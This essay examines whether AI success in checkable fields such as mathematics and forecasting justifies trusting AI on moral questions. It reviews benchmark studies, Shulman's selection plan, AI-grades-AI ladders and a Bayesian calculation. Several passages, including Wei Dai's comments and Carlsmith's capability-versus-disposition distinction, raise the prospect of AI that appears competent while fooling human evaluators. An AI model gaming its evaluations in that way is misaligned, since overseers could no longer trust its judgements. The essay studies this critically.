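None of these directly measures correctness, unless correctness simply is agreement or approval. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting moral verdicts with predicting how people answer mathematics questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would copy common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Anyone can expose that mistake by dividing 6 by a half. If most people make the same moral mistake, a system that copies it will be scored as correct, and there may be no calculation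 that exposes the mistake.

Combining many people's opinions can also produce a standard that nobody holds, a problem Snoswell and colleagues mention. Suppose three raters agree that a doctor should break a patient's confidence exactly when the danger to someone else is serious enough and she has tried hard enough to persuade the patient to speak.

| Rater | Is the danger serious enough? | Has she tried hard enough? | Should she break the confidence? |
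|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict the rule that all three raters accept.

Other studies measure which answers people think are better. In the best known, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, by Danica Dillion and three colleagues (2025), Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The correctness rating recorded only whether readers thought the advice was correct.

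Kilov and colleagues gave six language models and some human volunteers 12 short stories from earlier research, and asked them to pick out the morally important features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without deciding which verdicts were right. A second experiment used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and added answers from professional philosophers.

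The table shows how often raters would be expected to prefer each model over the human volunteers for picking out the important features. The percentages are converted from the published estimates using the kind of formula used for Elo ratings. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Stories from earlier research | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
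| GPT-o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests make the models look better than they are, because a tidy story has already picked out the details that matter. That is plausible, and the models may also have seen the older stories in training. But the raters also changed, from mostly North American in the first experiment to mostly British in the second. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger ones now in use.

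The philosophers did no better than the other volunteers on any of the five steps. This may be partly because the philosophers were competing with a selected group. For each story, the researchers used the best of four to six answers from ordinary volunteers in the first experiment, and they recruited volunteers in the same way for the second. It is also possible that philosophers are no better at this, or that they are better in ways the raters, who were members of the public, could not recognise, as Cholbi's credentials problem would predict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of quality was the raters' opinions.

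The raters agreed to some extent. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. If they had all chosen at random, the average would still have been about 62%, because each comparison had only about ten raters.

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable in the way people expect of each other, rather than looking for a single right answer to most hard moral questions. The model should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. A checker can test for consistency without an answer key, but she needs some settled judgements to say where the acceptable range ends.

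The reasons a model gives are useful to a manager only if they are the ones that led to its verdict. If she accepts its explanation of why the Christmas policy is unfair, she will expect it to apply the same reasoning to Easter. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones behind its verdict.

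## From success in checkable fields to trust on moral questions

Suppose the ward manager's AI system proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, forecasts hospital admissions better than she does and beats every human at Go. She can confirm these results without being able to produce them herself. She still can't check the system's answer that the Christmas policy is unfair, but she might trust that answer because the system has succeeded elsewhere.

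### The argument from games

One version of this thought starts from games:

1. A weak Go player can confirm that a program plays better than she does.
2. She can do this because good play is easier to recognise than to produce.
3. Good moral judgement is also easier to recognise than to produce.
4. So a person can confirm that an AI judges moral questions better than she does.

The weak player can confirm that the program is better, but line 2 gives the wrong reason. She does it by counting the score, not by recognising good moves. Even professional commentators, judging AlphaGo's move 37 by eye, changed their minds about it more than once.

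If the reason in line 2 were correct, line 3 would have to be the claim that people agree on a condition that settles who judged a moral question better, the way the rules of Go settle who won a game. People don't agree on such a condition for contested moral questions, which is McGrath's objection.

Suppose the manager tries to hold a match anyway. She and the AI each decide the same 100 difficult cases, and she marks both sets of answers by her own judgement. She will score 100, and if the AI disagrees with her on ten cases, it will score 90, whether it was wrong about those ten or she was. If the AI did the marking, it would win. A vote by the nurses would show only which answers were more popular.

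A defender of the argument can reply that the manager should hear the AI's reasons before she marks anything. The AI might point out that she forgot the nurse whose father is dying, and she might see at once that this matters. She could then mark the AI's answer correct by a standard she already held. Over many cases, she could confirm that the AI applies her own standards better than she does, because it overlooks less and contradicts itself less often. That may be enough for many everyday questions. But it doesn't help when the AI's standard differs from hers, or when the AI is persuasive enough to change her mind whether or not it is right.

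The defender can also give up on scoring moral answers and argue that a system that reasons well about everything people can check probably reasons well about morality too.

### Shulman's proposal

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, sets out several arguments of this kind. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, develop AIs able to find the correct answers to the most important moral questions. Even if AIs don't find those answers, he thinks they will probably get closer to them than humans do.

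The plan he finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a world with superhuman AI. It has three steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", which are general policies for forming beliefs. One AI might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on intuitions about broad principles. They might also differ in how far they prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data more closely.
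2. The developers find out which constitutions do best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful AIs the questions that nobody can check, and trust the answers.

Like Chisholm's particularism, Shulman's method judges rules for forming beliefs by how well they do on known cases. But Shulman's known cases all come from outside ethics, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the winning AI owes its success in physics to a strong preference for simple theories, which have often predicted new observations correctly in that field. In ethics, the same preference would lead the AI to favour utilitarianism, which has a single principle, over a view with a dozen separate duties. No observation has shown that simpler moral theories are more likely to be true, so the developers would have selected a moral view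 without testing it.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for other questions, and that morality may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning. He replies that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. If AIs whose constitutions are superintelligent and accurate in other fields can't do philosophy, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure of the answers.

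A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought thought this was too hasty. The reader argued that if checkable and uncheckable fields differ in ways that matter, people should think carefully about the differences and adjust for them. They don't have to simply extrapolate.

Shulman gave some of his own reasons in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He expects AI to extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. He argued that progress on such questions must be possible because some people already do better on them than others. Anyone can confirm this for forecasting once the events have happened. Someone who claims it for contested moral questions needs a way to measure who does better, which the manager lacked in her match.

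### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs' philosophical skill, and developers modify the AIs to do better, until some surpass most human philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which then grades the one after it. The graders assess how well a system reasons, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. They would, however, treat a wild enough conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning.

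This plan needs graders who can recognise better philosophy than they could write. Bentham's Bulldog says, surely correctly, that it is easier to see that the British philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. But many philosophers who admire Parfit's work reject his conclusions, so they evidently don't treat his skill as proof that he was right.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar worry, that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. The ladder could then lead in several directions without converging on the truth. He thinks this is far from obvious. Enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy may do the same for some moral theories, although biologists also had fossils and experiments.

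Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubts that AIs grading AIs would work as well as the plan needs. They also discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since people find it hard to evaluate work above their own level.

Small grading errors could also add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of selecting a real improvement, independently of the others, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A bad choice might do little harm if later graders could reverse it, but they would have learned their standards from the graders who made it.

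*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests a much simpler form of self-grading. A language model argued moral dilemmas from assigned ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, and training rewarded it for the quality of its arguments. The model became more decisive but easier to sway. The study concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving the moral judgement that consistency is supposed to indicate.

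Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has warned for years that AI may be bad at philosophy in ways people won't notice. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators of the time often drew hands with four or six fingers. Anyone can recognise a bad hand, so developers got quick feedback, and they could take more photographs of hands if they needed them. Good philosophy is scarce and slow to produce, and it is hard to tell whether a system is getting better at it. Dai later added that AI-generated hands had improved a lot, which fits his explanation.

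A commenter replied that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand power to it, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter conceded that the problem might be serious if nobody knows how to evaluate philosophy, but saw nothing special about it, since people also struggle to spot bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but he is less sure it could recover from bad philosophy, for example if many people used AI to lock in the values they happen to hold now.

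### Philosophical skill as a by-product

AIs might also become good at philosophy without anyone planning for it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs, but it gave people a general ability to reason, which they used to do philosophy. Building a superintelligence may likewise produce a general ability to reason that extends to philosophy.

Human history supports only part of this argument. General intelligence did produce philosophers, but they have disagreed about many of the main questions for centuries. Bentham's Bulldog adds that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. He says he finds either outcome plausible.

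He also argues that people plainly know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that an AI could probably imitate whatever allows people to know such things. One reader objected that this knowledge comes from physics. Observations support a precise theory, which implies that the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast light and stars move, so a star that crosses it has no reason to vanish. The objection is a good one because it identifies a theory that connects the checked cases to the unchecked one, and no comparable theory connects skill at mathematics to the truth about Christmas rotas.

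The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his subject offers a more promising link between success in checkable fields and trust on moral questions. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises his position that philosophy is a science much like the others. On this view, philosophy differs from physics or mathematics no more than those differ from each other, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that can do the work of scientists and mathematicians should also be able to do the work of philosophers.

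That post's author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two don't look very similar. He therefore found it "suspicious" to suppose that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both. A commenter on the post adds that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has at least an idealised formal model of how to learn from evidence, but philosophy has nothing like either.

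Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* distinguishes whether an AI is capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from whether it is disposed to do it. He expects advanced AIs to have the capability by default. A superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might not reason that way itself. Its results in mathematics would be evidence about its capability but very little evidence about this disposition.

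Carlsmith also suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to do some of this philosophy, especially in ethics. In that case, teaching an AI to do it may be more like bringing someone up in a particular culture than like teaching mathematics, where any rational being might arrive at similar methods. He takes manipulation as an example. People care about not being manipulated, but they have only a rough idea of what counts as manipulation. A very capable AI may not be able to settle this by asking them, because it may foresee that their answer will depend on how it phrases the question.

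He is still fairly hopeful. Philosophy draws on skills from fields where people can check the results, such as logic, law and forecasting, and he thinks training in those fields could help. But he acknowledges that ethics lacks the empirical feedback that forecasters eventually get. People can observe which moral views win general agreement, but not whether those views are right.

In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai said the essay didn't emphasise the difficulties enough. He doubts that human evaluations would be safe against an AI with superhuman optimisation ability, and he worries that AIs may look competent at philosophy without learning all the important parts of it. He expects it will be too late to pause if AIs surpass people in most fields but lag behind in philosophy. Their record in other fields would also mislead people most in that situation,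 because it would be excellent.

### What ten correct answers can show

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a record is worth. Suppose that half of all AI systems are sound reasoners, who get 90% of checkable questions right, and that the others get 60% right. The manager asks one system ten questions, and it answers all of them correctly. If each answer is independent of the others, a sound reasoner does this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, and an unsound one with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The chance that the system is sound rises from 50% to

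0.349 / (0.349 + 0.006) = 98%.

The manager wants to know something else, which is whether the system is morally reliable. Suppose that a sound reasoner is morally reliable with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.5. Then the chance that this system is morally reliable is

0.983 × 0.9 + 0.017 × 0.5 = 0.89.

But if sound reasoners are no more likely than others to be morally reliable, the figure stays at 0.5 no matter how many questions the system gets right. The manager may not know which assumption is true, and the last row of the table supposes that she thinks they are equally likely.

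| What the manager assumes | Chance of moral reliability before the test | After ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning helps (0.9 against 0.5) | 70% | 89% |
| Sound reasoning makes no moral difference | 50% | 50% |
| Each assumption is equally likely | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, a thousand more correct answers would add less than half a percentage point. The manager is already almost certain that the system is sound, and her remaining doubt is about whether soundness helps with morality. Her ten questions can't reduce that doubt, because the system was just as likely to answer them correctly either way.

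Shulman's plan has another statistical problem, but this one has a solution. If developers test 1,000 unsound systems on ten questions, about six will answer them all correctly by luck. A longer test would rule out nearly all of these lucky systems.

A test made up of checkable questions cannot distinguish two systems that differ only in their moral starting points, however long the test is. Suppose one starts from the principle that everyone should work the same number of Christmases, and the other from the principle that the nurses with the greatest need should get the day off. Both can count shifts, prove theorems, forecast how many nurses will resign under each policy, and predict what the nurses would say in a survey. Since both give the same answer to every checkable question, the test should not change how much the manager trusts one relative to the other.

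Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent systems would have better starting intuitions because they would lack common human biases, such as failing to grasp the scale of a large problem. Some of these biases cause checkable mistakes, and training could remove them. In other cases, people disagree about whether something is a bias. A woman who spends her savings on treatment for her own child, when the same money could save ten strangers, may understand the numbers, and whether she is making a mistake is a moral question.

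### Evidence that could connect the two

Developers can test part of the assumption. They could choose among epistemic constitutions by their results in mathematics and physics, then see whether the winners also do best at forecasting elections. If selection in some fields kept predicting success in others, developers would have a reason to expect it to work more widely. But they can only run such a test in fields with an agreed way of settling the answers, which ethics lacks. KataGo's weakness shows that even within one game, an excellent record can be a very poor guide to performance on unfamiliar cases.

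Bentham's Bulldog agreed in the comments that the AIs should also have to correctly answer philosophical questions on which people are already confident, which would add evidence from ethics itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an unreliable moral judge would fail. Suppose a morally reliable system gets 95% of settled cases right and an unreliable one gets 80%. Then 20 correct answers in a row would raise the probability that a system is reliable from 50% to 97%. But if the unreliable system gets 94%, because it has picked up the accepted answers from human writing, the same 20 answers would raise the probability only to 55%.

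A harder test would use a model whose training data didn't include the accepted answer. For example, developers could train a model only on texts from a time when most writers accepted slavery, and see whether it came to reject slavery through its own reasoning. Success would be much better evidence than a correct answer from a model trained on modern books. It would still be only one case, on which people now agree.

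Bentham's Bulldog gives considerable weight to convergence. If developers built several AIs by very different methods and the AIs reached similar moral conclusions, he would take that as evidence that they were tracking the truth. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have made them agree. AIs that learned from the same human writing may share its mistakes, as Goldman's follower shares his teacher's. Graders could also produce agreement by marking down conclusions that seem strange to them. In the podcast, Bentham's Bulldog warned that such grading could lock in something mediocre.

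Disagreement between AIs would be easier to interpret than agreement. If two AIs with equally good records give opposite answers to a moral question that has only one right answer, one of them is wrong despite its record. Developers could look for such cases by building systems with different moral starting points and letting them reflect. Carlsmith recommends experiments on how AIs reflect, in a safely contained setting. Agreement between systems with very different starting points would be better evidence than agreement between systems with the same one, though it could still come from something else they share, such as a training method.

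The reader who objected to Shulman's plan wanted people to assess the AIs' norms of reasoning directly, by asking whether those norms are plausible in their own right. This can expose some bad reasoners, such as a system that gives an argument more weight whenever its user likes the conclusion. People can see that this norm is bad without knowing the right moral answers. Carlsmith suggests that tools for inspecting an AI's internal processes could help people judge whether it reasons in ways they trust.

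People agree much less about the norms that distinguish one epistemic constitution from another, such as how much weight to give intuitions. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it could be a mistake to define good philosophy as the search for reflective equilibrium, and cites several philosophers who reject that method. Dai points out that, given how much people disagree, many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. AI developers would then have to impose one tradition on everyone else, reproduce all of them, mistakes included, or find a compromise. He finds none of these options attractive.

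### Experiments on transfer from checkable tasks

Researchers have begun to measure whether training a model on checkable tasks also improves its performance on other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. In some models, the gains in mathematics extended to other subjects and to tasks such as following instructions, but in others they did not.

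Those models differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method. In some runs, a program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the answer key. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without an answer key.

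The table shows some of the results. To test conversation, Yin and colleagues used two sets of open-ended requests and had a larger language model, Qwen2-72B, compare each answer with another model's. The conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons won, and AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for answer length.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
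|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with an answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, with an answer key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation, producing 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable questions don't seem to close the gap, since another model trained with the same kind of key on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The copy trained on conversation did about as well on mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. This suggests that the two kinds of task draw on some of the same abilities, which is mildly encouraging for Shulman's proposal.

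However, "better" in the conversation columns means that another language model preferred the answer, and an answer that is pleasant to read may still give bad moral advice. The reward model was also trained on human preferences, and the judge may favor the same features, which would give conversation training some advantage. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the order stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for conversation training.

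Studies of moral reasoning in language models have reached different conclusions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as expert humans. *MoReBench* (2025) finds shortcomings in the moral reasoning of the then-leading models, and reports that a model's results on mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well it did on moral dilemmas.

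*MoReBench* has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma and weighted each criterion from −3 to 3. A language model judged which criteria each tested model's reasoning met. The lack of correlation between these scores and mathematics performance is evidence that skill in mathematics does not easily transfer to moral reasoning. It is not conclusive, because the main scores come from the models' recorded thinking, and the researchers had only summaries of that thinking for most commercial models. Some of the variation in scores may therefore reflect what each company chose to reveal.

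The researchers also tested whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. They had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted this result because they hold that a dilemma can have several defensible answers. However, a model could therefore earn a high score while arguing for either side, so the score would not help the manager choose a side.
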